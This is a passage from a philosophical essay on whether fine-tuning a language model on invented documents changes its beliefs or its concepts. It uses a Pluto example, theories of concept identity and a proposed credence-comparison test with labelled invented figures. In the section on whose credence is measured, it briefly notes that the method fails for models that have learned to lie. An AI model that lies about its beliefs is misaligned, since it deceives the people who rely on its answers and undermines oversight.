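One answer is to count only some inferences as part of the concept. The inference from "It is a planet" to "It orbits a star" might count, while the inference to "It is one of nine" doesn't. If we count only the inferences in the definition, we get the expected result for Pluto, because only the B model has a new definition. But we then need a principled way to choose which inferences count, and this looks very much like the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences that Quine attacked. Fodor and Lepore concluded that there is no stable position between counting all inferences and counting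 none.

Many holists say that communication and changes of mind require only similar concepts. Fodor and Lepore object that this assumes what it is meant to explain. For example, a husband and wife might be said to have similar concepts of a cat because they share most of their beliefs about cats, such as that cats are smaller than dogs, but they share that belief only if they mean the same thing by "dog".

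Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, answer this objection by measuring the similarity of words by how often they occur near other words. In their toy example, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing". The counts are 48, 4 and 2 for "cat", and 0, 10 and 47 for "bird". If we treat each word's counts as a vector, the cosine similarity is 0.61 between "dog" and "cat" but 0.06 between "cat" and "bird". The calculation uses counts of word forms, so we don't need to know beforehand that two speakers share a concept of a paw.

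Grindrod and his co-authors also ask how much these similarities change as a collection of texts grows. They count only the movement of words relative to each other, because the whole space can rotate without affecting the distances between words. They built one model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and then added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. They built another from Wikipedia and a philosophy encyclopedia. From such comparisons, they conclude that a word's resistance to change is roughly proportional to how often and how consistently people use it.

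This is good evidence that a few new sentences need not disturb a whole language. It doesn't help us distinguish the two Pluto models, because changes of belief also affect which words appear together. Set A would bring "Pluto" closer to "mistake", and Set B would bring "planet" closer to "neighbourhood". The size of each shift would depend partly on how many documents the engineers used, which has nothing to do with whether a belief or a concept changed.

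### Reference and community

Some holists think that a word has two kinds of meaning, one that depends on the inferences drawn with it and one that is what it refers to. Two people who draw different inferences with "cat" can still disagree about cats, because they refer to the same animals. If shared reference is enough to explain this, we could try using it as the criterion for sameness of concept. A word would then express the same concept at two times if and only if, at both times, the right kind of causal link connected it to the same things or to the same community's standard for using it.

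Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argued that a word's meaning depends on its links with things in the world. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the oceans contain XYZ, a liquid that we can't distinguish from water at normal temperatures. Travellers from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same there as at home, until they discovered the chemical difference. A person on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could be in the same psychological state and still use "water" for different liquids. Putnam added that most of us rely on other people to recognise what our words apply to, as when many people talk about gold but only a few know how to test for it.

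Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis in his hands and ankles for years and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, so the man gives up his belief and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same pains and the same inner speech, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments like the one in his thigh. There, he would be right to say that he has "arthritis" in his thigh. In the philosopher Michael McKinsey's summary, the man in that community seems to have no beliefs about arthritis. Up to the visit to the doctor, only the community differs between the two cases, so the man's concepts must depend partly on how other people talk.

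Some philosophers reply that Burge's patient had his own concept, which covered thighs as well as joints, and that his belief was therefore true. But then it is hard to explain why he accepted the doctor's correction instead of saying that they were talking about different things. These philosophers can say that he adopted the doctor's usage only for convenience, but this seems wrong for a patient who was worried about having arthritis and was relieved to hear that he was mistaken.

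It is harder to say which links are of the right kind. If foxes on dark nights often make someone say "cat", foxes are causally linked to her word, yet we want to say she is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several proposals for separating correct from incorrect uses and finds none convincing. An unbroken chain of speakers doesn't guarantee that a word keeps the same reference. In an example that Gareth Evans made famous, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. It came to name the island after European travellers and map-makers misunderstood it, though each meant to use the name as others did.

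### Origins

In *Seven Puzzles of Thought and How to Solve Them* (2012), the philosophers Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye avoid this problem by allowing a concept to change its reference. They hold that two uses involve the same concept if and only if they go back to the same origin. In their words, concepts differ by "their historical origins, as opposed to their semantic or epistemic properties" (quoted in Mousavian and Zarepour, 2018, *Concept originalism, reference-shift and belief reports*). "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" express different concepts because people introduced them on different occasions. "Meat" still expresses the concept it expressed in the twelfth century, although it then applied to anything edible.

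Originalism answers the problem of branching by treating rest mass and relativistic mass as new concepts, each with its own origin, so neither has to be identical to the classical concept of mass. The speaker's intentions help to decide whether a use has a new origin. If the map-makers meant to follow Marco Polo's use of "Madagascar", they kept his concept and changed its reference by accident, but if they gave up on his notes and chose the name afresh, they created a new concept. Valtonen (2026), in *Conceptual Engineering*, welcomes this result because people who want to improve a concept can then choose whether to revise or replace it.

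The drawback is that we can no longer use sameness of concept to tell whether two speakers disagree. On this view, a medieval cook who says "Onions are meat" and a modern cook who denies it have the same concepts, yet both may be right. In *An Originalist Theory of Concepts*, Sainsbury and Tye (2011) treat concepts as vehicles of content, whereas we have been using "concept" for what a word contributes to the content, so the two views are partly about different things. An originalist can say that the B model kept its concept of a planet and also agree that its sentences about planets have new content.

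### What a network inherits from its training text

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, a person can become able to think about a kind such as water through contact with it, by hearing about it from others, or by developing a theory of it. A model trained only on text has never observed the planets, but astronomers who had observed them wrote some of its training texts. If training on text counts as a way of hearing from others, a causal chain runs from the planets through the astronomers and their writing to the model's weights. Most people have a similar link with Neptune, which they have never seen.

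People who pick up a word usually intend to use it as others do, but it is doubtful that a network intends anything. A defender could answer that training plays the same role, because it adjusts the weights whenever the model's predictions depart from what people wrote. This answer is reasonable for the training period, but afterwards the weights stay fixed, so a user who corrects the model in conversation has no lasting effect on how it uses the word.

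The documents in Set A are invented, but they use "planet" as other English texts do, so the A model's word keeps its link to the community. Set B connects the model with a community that has adopted a new standard. If the current definition fixes the concept, the B model has a new concept. But *Conceptual Change in Perspective* (2020) argues that people whose definitions seem incompatible treat one another as saying the same thing when they are trying to understand a single subject correctly. If astronomers before and after 2006 were doing that, the B model may have kept its concept. This is more plausible for a definition that reports a discovery, such as the chemical composition of water, than for one that astronomers adopted by a vote.

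A social criterion even allows a concept to change without retraining. Suppose people are still using the original model, unaltered, years after the new definition. If the meaning of its words depends on the texts it was trained on, it still has the old concept, but if the meaning depends on how its current users use those words, it has acquired the new one. Inspecting the network could not reveal this change, because every weight would be the same.

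### Function

A functional criterion counts a concept as the same at two times if and only if it does the same job at both times. Michael Prinzing defended this view in 2018, arguing that concepts are tools. A tool's design can improve while its purpose stays the same. Likewise, a functional criterion lets scientists improve a definition without changing the subject.

In *The Epistemic Goal of a Concept* (2010), the philosopher Ingo Brigandt distinguishes a scientific concept's reference, its inferential role and its epistemic goal, which is roughly what scientists want to find out or explain by using it. He uses the history of the gene concept to illustrate that scientists can have good reason to change the reference or the inferential role if the change serves the goal. In *A critique of Chalmers and Jackson's account of concepts*, he argues that a theory based on intensions doesn't adequately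 explain why such changes are rational. But he thinks the goal can change too, so he doesn't give a strict functional criterion of identity.

To apply such a criterion, we have to specify the concept's job. Cheon (2023), in *The Function of Scientific Concepts*, uses the example of "orbit", which early modern astronomers introduced to predict the paths of planets more accurately and to explain them by physical causes. In a case like this, we can find the job by looking at what the inquirers were trying to do. But Cheon objects that Brigandt's only reason for including goals in concepts is that they help explain why a change of meaning was rational. If we assigned a goal only after deciding that a change was rational, the explanation would be circular. A functionalist could avoid this by first identifying the goal from the problems scientists set themselves and the results they counted as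 successes.

This still leaves open how detailed the description of a concept's job should be. The job of "planet" is the same under the old and new definitions if that job is to pick out the main bodies that orbit a star, but not if it is to cover every large round body that orbits the Sun directly. Some concepts also have several jobs. People use "marriage" to keep track of a legal status, a religious sacrament and a kind of romantic relationship, and they disagree about which of these matters. Prinzing concludes that when such jobs conflict, people are using more than one concept. Valtonen objects that a functional criterion then splits concepts in much the same places as a criterion based on meaning, and so loses its advantage.

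It is also unclear who should specify a concept's job in a neural network. Training gives every part of a language model the same task of helping to predict text, which is too general to distinguish one concept from another. Engineers could describe what a direction contributes to later layers. Users could instead describe what they want from the word "planet", but a historian who reads old star catalogues wants something different from a teacher who follows the current textbook. A functionalist may accept that the B model kept its concept for one purpose and lost it for another, which is coherent but gives no single answer to whether the concept persisted.

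### Shared latent variables

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from Quine's observation that two theories can make the same predictions but have very different internal structures. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain their observations with latent variables, which are quantities they don't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a die. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable contains all the information in hers, whatever variable he uses.

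Let *X₁* and *X₂* be two observations, such as detailed measurements of two separate regions of a gas. A latent variable *Λ* is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(*X₁*, *X₂* | *Λ*) = P(*X₁* | *Λ*) × P(*X₂* | *Λ*). Once we know *Λ*, neither observation tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: *Λ* = *f₁*(*X₁*) = *f₂*(*X₂*) for some functions *f₁* and *f₂*. Either observation alone is enough to work out *Λ*.

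Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions when the gas is in equilibrium. We can estimate it very precisely from either region, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to *X₁* and *X₂*, and that both of their latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is also redundant. Redundancy is enough because it means that *f₁*(*X₁*) and *f₂*(*X₂*) both equal Alice's variable. By mediation, *X₁* and *X₂* are independent given the value of Bob's variable, so *f₁*(*X₁*) and *f₂*(*X₂*) are too. Alice's variable is therefore independent of itself given Bob's, which is possible only if each value of Bob's variable allows a single value of hers.

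Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob might use *X₁* or *X₂* as his latent variable. Both trivially satisfy mediation, so Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if she could recover it from either one. When Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each variable is a function of the other. This suggests that two agents share a concept if and only if they agree in their predictions about some observations and represent the same natural latent over them, up to a relabelling of its values. Wentworth and Lorell present their result as one about translation, not as a criterion for sameness of concept.

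The result doesn't refute Quine's argument from proxy functions. If Alice writes 1 for hot and 0 for cold, and Bob does the reverse, each variable is a function of the other. The theorem shows that they carry the same information, but it leaves open how we should assign referents to their values.

Fine-tuning may break the assumption that the agents agree in their predictions. The theorem is robust to small departures from mediation and redundancy, but in an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, someone who appears to be one of its authors says they have no similar result for small disagreements, only partial ways around the problem. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes how arguably small differences in prediction can sometimes make the theorem fail badly. It adds that the agents could in principle settle these differences by experiment. That would work for two scientists,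 but it doesn't help us compare two models whose weights are already fixed.

Another possible reply is to choose observations on which the models still agree. The A model predicts different photographs of the region where Pluto should be, but perhaps the same photographs of Neptune. Set B adds no information about what telescopes would show. Let *X₁* and *X₂* be two long series of observations of one body and its surroundings. Each series nearly determines the body's mass, its orbit and what lies near it, and these properties together form an approximate natural latent.

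Being a planet isn't a natural latent over these observations, because both series reveal the body's mass and so remain dependent when we know only that it is a planet. But either series alone reveals whether the body is a planet in the old sense, so this property is redundant, which is all the proof above required of Alice's variable. If the B model's internal variables explain the observations well enough to satisfy mediation, they therefore determine which bodies are planets in the old sense. They also determine which are planets in the new sense, and so do the original model's. The theorem doesn't show which property either model uses, or which one its word "planet" expresses. Asking a language model about telescope observations is also an idealisation, because the model predicts text, and both training sets change its predictions about texts that mention planets.

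### Verdicts on the Pluto models

By most of these criteria, the A model kept its concept of a planet. They give different results for the B model, and several give no definite result until we choose a standard, a purpose or a set of observations.

| Criterion | A model: Pluto never existed | B model: new definition of "planet" |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential role, all inferences | Changed | Changed |
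| Inferential role, privileged inferences | Same | Changed, if the definition is privileged |
| Inferential role, similarity | Probably similar | Probably similar |
| Reference and community | Same | Changed if the current definition fixes the concept; same if both definitions aim to describe one subject |
| Origin | Same | Same, unless the new definition introduced a new concept |
| Function | Same | Same for a broadly described job; changed for some narrower ones |
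| Natural latents | No guarantee for observations of Pluto; old concept recoverable elsewhere if predictions agree and mediation holds | Old and new concepts both recoverable under the same conditions; no verdict on the word |

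## How would the credence test be applied to a fine-tuned model?

The updating test is the easiest of these criteria to turn into an experiment, because it needs only a model's answers before and after fine-tuning. The procedure below applies Chalmers's criterion to language models, which he doesn't do himself. He can stipulate that Fred is fully rational and that E states everything relevant Fred has learned, but engineers can't stipulate either of these things about a model they fine-tune.

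### The procedure

Suppose we want to know whether "planet" has kept its meaning in a fine-tuned model.

1. Choose a sentence S that contains the word, such as "Pluto is a planet".
2. Write a statement E of what the training texts report.
3. Put E in the original model's context, which is the text it receives before it answers, and ask whether S is true. The answer gives cr₁(S|E).
4. Ask the tuned model whether S is true, without giving it E, since it has already trained on those reports. The answer gives cr₂(S).
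5. Compare the two credences.

If the two credences are close, the test finds no sign of conceptual change. If they are far apart, the content of S may have changed, but E may also have left something out, or the model may not have updated rationally.

A language model gives probabilities to pieces of text, so we need a way to get from these to a credence in a sentence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose asking the model "Is it the case that S?" They add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get as(S), and those of all the replies that dissent to get ds(S). The credence is then

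cr(S) = as(S) / (as(S) + ds(S)).

Suppose the original model gives a total probability of 0.57 to replies that assent to "Pluto is a planet", 0.03 to replies that dissent, and 0.40 to replies such as "Astronomers disagree about that". Its credence is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.03), or 0.95. Hofweber and colleagues think it may be enough in practice to count only "yes" and "no". Small errors matter little because the updating test only requires distinguishing high credences from low ones. Larger errors would matter, and only experiments can show how much the figures depend on the wording of the question.

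A study by Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson is a close precedent for comparing a model with its own earlier probabilities. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes how they trained models on an artificial language about a few objects arranged in order, and compared each model's probabilities before and after an update. They wanted to see how well the models met Bayesian standards, not to detect conceptual change.

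Step 1 needs more than one sentence, because training can change a model's response to one wording without changing its response to other wordings of the same claim. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see it to fly to Rome, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". He adds that such models can handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. We should therefore also try "One of the planets is Pluto" and some translations. If Set B were entirely in English, the B model might reject "Pluto is a planet" but still accept the French translation, which would suggest that only the English word had changed.

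### The Pluto models in numbers

All the credences in this example are invented. The original model's credence in "Pluto is a planet" is 0.95. For Set A, let E be "Pluto never existed. An instrument fault produced the moving dot on the photographs." With E in its context, the original model's credence falls to 0.04. The A model's credence without E is 0.05. The two match, so the test classifies the A model as having changed a belief, as we expected.

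For Set B, let E be "Astronomers have adopted a new definition, under which a planet must have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit." The original model already has the information that Pluto travels through a belt of icy bodies. It follows the stated definition, and its credence falls to 0.06. The B model's credence is 0.05, so the two also match, and the test doesn't detect the change of concept. Heck's objection predicts this failure, since the original model was already disposed to follow a change in usage.

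We can try to repair the test by giving both models the same description of Pluto, without naming it or mentioning how anyone uses words. If the description named Pluto, the A model might answer that there is no such body, and we would be measuring its belief about Pluto again. Let D be "A round body about 2,400 kilometres across orbits the Sun directly, mostly beyond Neptune. Thousands of icy bodies move through the same region, and together they outweigh it." We then ask each model whether this body is a planet.

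| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model: "Pluto is a planet", given E | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Tuned model: "Pluto is a planet" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Updating test | Match | Match |
| Original model: "This body is a planet", given D | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Tuned model: "This body is a planet", given D | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Test with the description | Match | Mismatch |

The description reveals the change in the B model. A real model trained on text from before 2006 might assign a credence below 0.92, because astronomers were already arguing about Pluto. Most current models could not serve as the original, because they were trained on text about the 2006 definition. An experimenter could train a model only on older text, or invent a new definition for some other word.

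### What the repair assumes

The repaired test is no longer the updating test, which would require us to put the new definition into the original model's context along with D, because the B model has learned that definition. The original model would then classify the body as not a planet, and the two models would match again. The repaired test produces a mismatch only because it leaves the definition out.

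Leaving it out seems reasonable, since it is about a word. But Set B also contains sentences such as "Pluto is not a planet, because it has not cleared its neighbourhood", which both state a fact about Pluto and show how the writer uses "planet". We have to judge case by case which parts of Set B are evidence about the solar system and which are evidence about usage, and we have no theory of meaning to settle this for us. The repaired test is in effect a rough intension test with a very short description.

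The test also assumes that the words in D mean the same to both models. Suppose we had written in D that the body "has not cleared its neighbourhood". The original model might take this to be true of any body whose orbit another body crosses, including Neptune, because Pluto crosses its orbit. The textbooks in Set B use the phrase in a technical sense, in which Neptune has cleared its neighbourhood and Pluto has not. The original model would then suppose that the body was like Neptune or Pluto, and the B model would suppose that it was like Pluto. They could therefore give different answers even if "planet" meant the same to both.

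This is why D uses "outweigh" and "round". Because of the basic-vocabulary problem, we can't prove that these words have kept their meaning, but we can search Set B to check that its authors use them as earlier writers did. This is independent evidence of the kind the test needs, though not conclusive, because fine-tuning can have effects that nobody would predict from reading the texts.

If the description is short, the two models may also hold different beliefs about the body it describes. Perhaps the model learned from Set B that bodies in icy belts are loose heaps of rubble, which it would not call planets under either definition. We can look for this by asking both models other questions about the same body, such as whether it has a solid surface or could hold an atmosphere. If they agree on these and disagree only about "planet", a difference of belief is a less likely explanation.

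### Are training texts evidence?

In the updating test, E must state what the subject has learned. In *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, Chalmers takes evidence sentences to report experiences or observable states of affairs. A model trained on Set A makes no astronomical observations. We could say it learns that Pluto never existed, that many documents report this, or only that documents of a certain kind tend to continue in a certain way.

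The choice of E affects the result. Suppose the original model's credence in "Pluto is a planet" is 0.04 on the supposition that Pluto never existed, but 0.60 on the supposition that thousands of documents from unknown sources say it never existed. The fine-tuned A model's credence is 0.05, which matches the original's under the first version of E but is far below it under the second. The mismatch arises because fine-tuning made the model more credulous about these documents than the original would have been, a change unrelated to the concept of a planet.

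Hofweber and colleagues give a reason to prefer the weakest description. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a model trained only to predict text succeed if they help predict the text, whether or not they represent the world correctly. Such states may represent Pluto, but Hofweber and colleagues conclude that they aren't beliefs. They think further training that rewards true answers can make truth a standard for a model's states, though they note that raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

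Chalmers answers a similar worry by suggesting that a model may need generally true beliefs about the world to predict text as well as possible. This is plausible for a large and varied collection of text, but it doesn't help with Set A, because the best way to predict documents about Pluto's nonexistence is to represent Pluto as a mistake, even though it exists.

Training texts also often give no indication of how far to trust them. Hase and colleagues observe that researchers who edit a model typically give it a bare claim, such as that the Space Needle is in London, with no source or surrounding conversation, so nothing determines how much the model should revise. In their experiment, they had to choose a weight for each new claim. Suppose a person could have attended any of three schools, and nine sentences in the training text name the first. Their method starts each school with a count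 of one, so the second school has a probability of 1/12, or about 0.08. To raise this to 0.95, an edit has to count as 208 more sentences naming the second school, since 209/220 is 0.95. The number of documents in Set A doesn't settle its weight either, because 40,000 documents may all repeat one story.

We can avoid choosing a weight if we measure how far the tuned model has come to accept E. Let E be the claim that Pluto never existed, and suppose the A model's credence in it is only 0.8. Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence tells us what to expect for "Pluto is a planet":

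0.04 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.22.

A model with a credence of 0.22 would therefore pass the test, although simply comparing that figure with 0.04 might have suggested a problem. This version tests only whether the model draws the same conclusions from E as before, not how it came to accept E. That seems right for a test of concepts, because being too trusting is a different fault from changing what a word means.

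Measuring the model against its own earlier credences also avoids a problem in research on model editing. Hase and colleagues ask what a model should conclude if it learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, Canadian, or from some third country, and nobody knows what probabilities would be correct. We can run the updating test without them. If the original model gave "Obama is American" a credence of 0.6 on the supposition that the two are compatriots, the tuned model should also give it about 0.6.

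### Has E left anything out?

Experimenters who test a model have one advantage over psychologists who study people, because they can keep a copy of every text in the fine-tuning set. But they can't usually put all of it into the original model's context, so they have to summarise it, and a summary may omit something relevant. Suppose a few of the invented papers in Set A mention that astronomers have stopped calling small icy bodies planets. If E reports only that Pluto never existed, the A model may differ from the original on other icy bodies, and we would wrongly suspect a change of concept that E, properly written, would have led us to expect. (As with Set B, a fuller E would hide the change, if there was one.)

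E doesn't have to report everything in the texts, because for Fred it was enough to include all the evidence relevant to his sentence about bachelors. We can check roughly whether a summary is complete enough by adding details from the texts until the original model's credence in S stops changing. This check can still miss effects that depend on thousands of documents together, such as how often two words occur near each other. It would help to fine-tune another copy of the original model on documents of the same length and style that are unrelated to astronomy. If this copy shows the same mismatch, the content of Set A didn't cause it.

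### Can a change in weights be rational?

Chalmers infers conceptual change from a mismatch only when the subject is fully rational. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two ways of not being rational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she fails to meet a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no standard of rationality applies to it. If fine-tuning is arational, a mismatch is not evidence about the model's concepts, and it would also be wrong to call the model irrational.

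They argue that people's beliefs should be coherent because people are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. A model trained only to predict text learns from writers who contradict each other, so it has no comparable reason to be coherent. Training for truthfulness may give it one. But their argument is mainly about a model's beliefs at a single time, whereas the updating test relies on a rule about how beliefs should change.

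That rule is hard to apply to a network because a network learns and supposes through such different processes. Fred himself works out what follows, both when he supposes that a tidy bachelor exists and when he later meets one. When the original model reads E in its context, it computes an answer with its weights fixed. In fine-tuning, an outside algorithm adjusts those weights to make the training texts more probable. Hase and colleagues see no reason why a few such adjustments should produce the rationally required changes in belief. Neither pretraining on a fixed collection of text nor further training on fixed ratings teaches a model to revise its beliefs when the world changes. As evidence on the other side, they mention that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from the kinds of data that are more useful for predicting later data.

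Their experiment shows how badly an edit can fail to change a network's answers to related questions. They built an artificial world from facts in Wikidata, in which a person's school makes some occupations more likely. They trained a network of 83 million parameters on sentences about this world, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to work out what an ideal reasoner would conclude from each edit. In one case they changed the school of a woman called Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The network learned the new school but didn't update her occupation to match. It didn't even accept the new claim when "is true" was added to it. When an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the network answered that question correctly only 1 per cent of the time. Its average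 error on such questions, measured against the Bayesian model's probabilities, rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

The updating test would have found a mismatch if the original network had given "politician" a high probability with the new school in its context. But it would be absurd to conclude that the word "politician" had changed its meaning for this network. The network was tiny by current standards, and each edit trained it on a single sentence. Training on thousands of documents that spell out a claim's consequences can work better, as Slocum and colleagues found for plausible falsehoods.

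But if the documents in Set A spell out the consequences, for example by repeatedly stating that Pluto is not a planet, the A model may just have learned to reject "Pluto is a planet". Its low credence then tells us little about how it would apply the concept. Sentences that the training texts don't contain, such as "The body that Clyde Tombaugh reported in 1930 is a planet", are better because they test whether the model infers consequences that the texts don't state. However, an edit is also least likely to spread to these sentences.

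We don't have to settle whether an update can be rational if we can measure how regular it is. Suppose the tuned model departs from the original's conditional credence on 20 of 200 sentences that depend on E but don't contain "planet". If it departs on 140 of 200 comparable sentences that do contain the word, fine-tuning has affected "planet" in particular. If it departs on only about 20, the mismatches are probably ordinary fine-tuning errors. This weakens Chalmers's criterion from a principle about ideal subjects to a statistical comparison, but an experimenter could carry out that comparison.

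### Whose credence is it?

Even if an update is regular, the two credences we compare may belong to different speakers. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas imagines an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One believes a set of propositions A, another believes a set B, and a third accepts both sets, including the contradictions between them. He generated 10,000 short documents from such authors and trained a small network on them. To predict these documents well, a network has to represent what each kind of author believes, but it does not need to hold any single set of beliefs itself. On this view, as Hase and colleagues explain, a model has no beliefs apart from those of the authors it represents in a given context, so it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes.

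The B model may therefore have learned only that people who write textbooks use "planet" in the new way. It might reject "Pluto is a planet" in what looks like an exam question but accept it in a letter from 1995. We can reduce this problem by presenting every question to both models in the same setting, such as a conversation between the same two people. The result would apply only to the concept expressed in that setting, so we would have to repeat the test for other settings.

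Some fine-tuning deliberately changes how a model speaks. ICLR Blogposts gives the example of turning a neutral assistant into a consistently sarcastic one. If a sarcastic model replies "Oh yes, Pluto is definitely a planet", the formula counts this as assent. The model's credence then seems to have changed, although its beliefs and concepts have not. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their method also fails for models that have learned to lie.

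Training a model to be more cautious can cause a less obvious error. The original model gave 0.57 to assent and 0.03 to dissent, so its credence was 0.95. If training it to decline questions divides both figures by ten, the credence is 0.057 / 0.060, which is still 0.95. This is an advantage of leaving evasive replies out of the formula. But if training it to avoid confident claims reduces assent to 0.03 and leaves dissent unchanged, the credence falls to 0.5, even though the model has learned nothing about Pluto. A similar drop across many unrelated sentences would suggest that the training had changed how readily the model says yes.

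The way a model expresses uncertainty can change too. Hase and colleagues point out that a model that is 80 per cent confident of an answer could either give it a probability of 0.8 or always give it and add "I am 80% sure of it". If fine-tuning moves a model from the first to the second, the probability of the answer rises from 0.8 to 1. Nobody yet knows which better reflects a given model's confidence, so we should measure the answer's probability and the model's stated confidence before and after training.

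### Editing beliefs and logging thoughts

Philosophical work on model editing has begun to distinguish changes of belief from changes of concept, but it offers no test for telling them apart. ICLR Blogposts sorts edits into four kinds: corrections of single facts, changes to whole relations such as that between countries and capitals, changes in how a model organises its concepts, and changes of character. It recommends editing a model's beliefs while leaving its wider scheme of concepts alone. Under this classification, Set A belongs with the corrections of single facts and Set B with the changes in organisation. But the blog post links the kinds mainly to editing methods and to how widely an edit spreads, and neither reliably shows whether an edit changes a belief or a concept. For example, removing Pluto from the history of astronomy would affect far more of a model's answers than adding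 one clause to the definition of "planet".

Chalmers asks how we could know what a model believes. He distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which aims to identify the concepts a system uses, from propositional interpretability, which aims to identify its attitudes to whole propositions. A list of active concepts is not enough to explain behaviour, because *kill* and *humans* could be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" or in one that represents "Don't kill humans". As a long-term goal, he proposes a thought log, which would record a system's goals, judgments and credences over time. An entry for a chess program might record its judgment, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win.

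A thought log alone would not distinguish the two Pluto models, because both logs might contain the entry "Judges, with credence 0.05, that Pluto is a planet". To write this entry for the B model, the interpreter must already have decided which concept the model's word "planet" expresses. Chalmers adapts a proposal by David Lewis that offers a way to avoid this problem. In 1974 Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believed, desired and meant. Lewis wanted to state Karl's beliefs both in Karl's language and in ours.

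We can do the same for the two models by treating the original model's language as ours. The A model has a low credence in "Pluto is a planet" in both languages. The B model has a low credence in the sentence as it uses the words now, but a high credence in what the original model meant by it. Finding an expression in the B model's language that translates the original's "planet" is the difficult part. "Planet in the traditional sense" is an obvious candidate. We could test it by giving both models many descriptions like D and checking whether the B model applies that phrase to the bodies that the original model called planets. The credence test thus helps us choose a translation, which we then use to write the log.

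This test uses only the model's answers as evidence. Quine would have accepted that limit, and so would Donald Davidson, who wanted to interpret people from their behaviour alone. But Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about Karl. Chalmers similarly recommends letting the interpreter of an artificial network use its weights, activations and training history as well as its outputs. If two translations fit the B model's answers equally well, these additional facts might give us a reason to prefer one.

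## Do language models have conditional credences stable enough to test?

In the Pluto example, we assumed that a model has a definite credence in a sentence given a supposition, and that we can read this credence from the model's answers. Experiments support this only in part. The most coherent current models give probabilities that nearly obey the rules of probability, and rewording a question rarely turns a high credence into a low one. Fine-tuning is a bigger problem, because a model often draws fewer conclusions from a fact in its fine-tuning texts than from the same fact in its context. The updating test would count this difference as a change of concept.

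### Three ways to read a credence

The formula we used for the Pluto models uses the probabilities of possible replies, so it measures how strongly a model is disposed to answer yes rather than no. We could instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but its answer would depend on what it has learned to write in response to such questions. A probe uses the activations rather than the reply to estimate whether the model represents the sentence as true, and it may pick up information that the model never uses in its answers.

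The three methods can disagree badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly full confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. Probes on the same questions partly separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), activations just after the answer explained 38 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained, so stated confidence depends on more than those probabilities.

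*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, probes and the agreement among repeated answers under 30 conditions, and concluded that they do not measure the same quantity. Much of what its probes detected about factual recall could also be predicted from the question alone, so a probe may detect that a question is easy rather than what the model believes.

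These studies mostly measure a model's confidence that its own answer is right. For a yes-or-no question, we can convert this into a credence, since a model that answers "no" with confidence 0.9 has a credence of 0.1 in the sentence it was asked about. But the studies don't show which method of measurement gives the model's real credence, so we should use at least two. If "planet" has changed its meaning, the mismatch should appear with both.

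### When does the number measure a belief?

With people, we can find out credences by offering bets, such as the £1 ticket on robot cats. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the winnings and might not care about money if it could. They propose looking for a representation of truth inside the model, and give four conditions for calling it belief-like, each of which comes in degrees:

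- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions whose answers we expect the model to know.
- Coherence: its values obey the probability rules, cover logical combinations of sentences, and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence.
- Uniformity: one way of decoding it works across different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it detects belief. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had classified simple sentences correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had found something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.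 Similarly, a probe on the A model might detect what astronomy texts say about Pluto, which would be hard to distinguish from the model's own belief.

For the credence test, coherence matters most, because a probability rule defines conditional credence.

### Do the numbers obey the rules of probability?

The test measures cr(S|E) by putting E in the model's context. We could also calculate it from the model's unconditional credences, as cr(S and E) / cr(E). If the two results differ, the model has no single conditional credence for the test to use.

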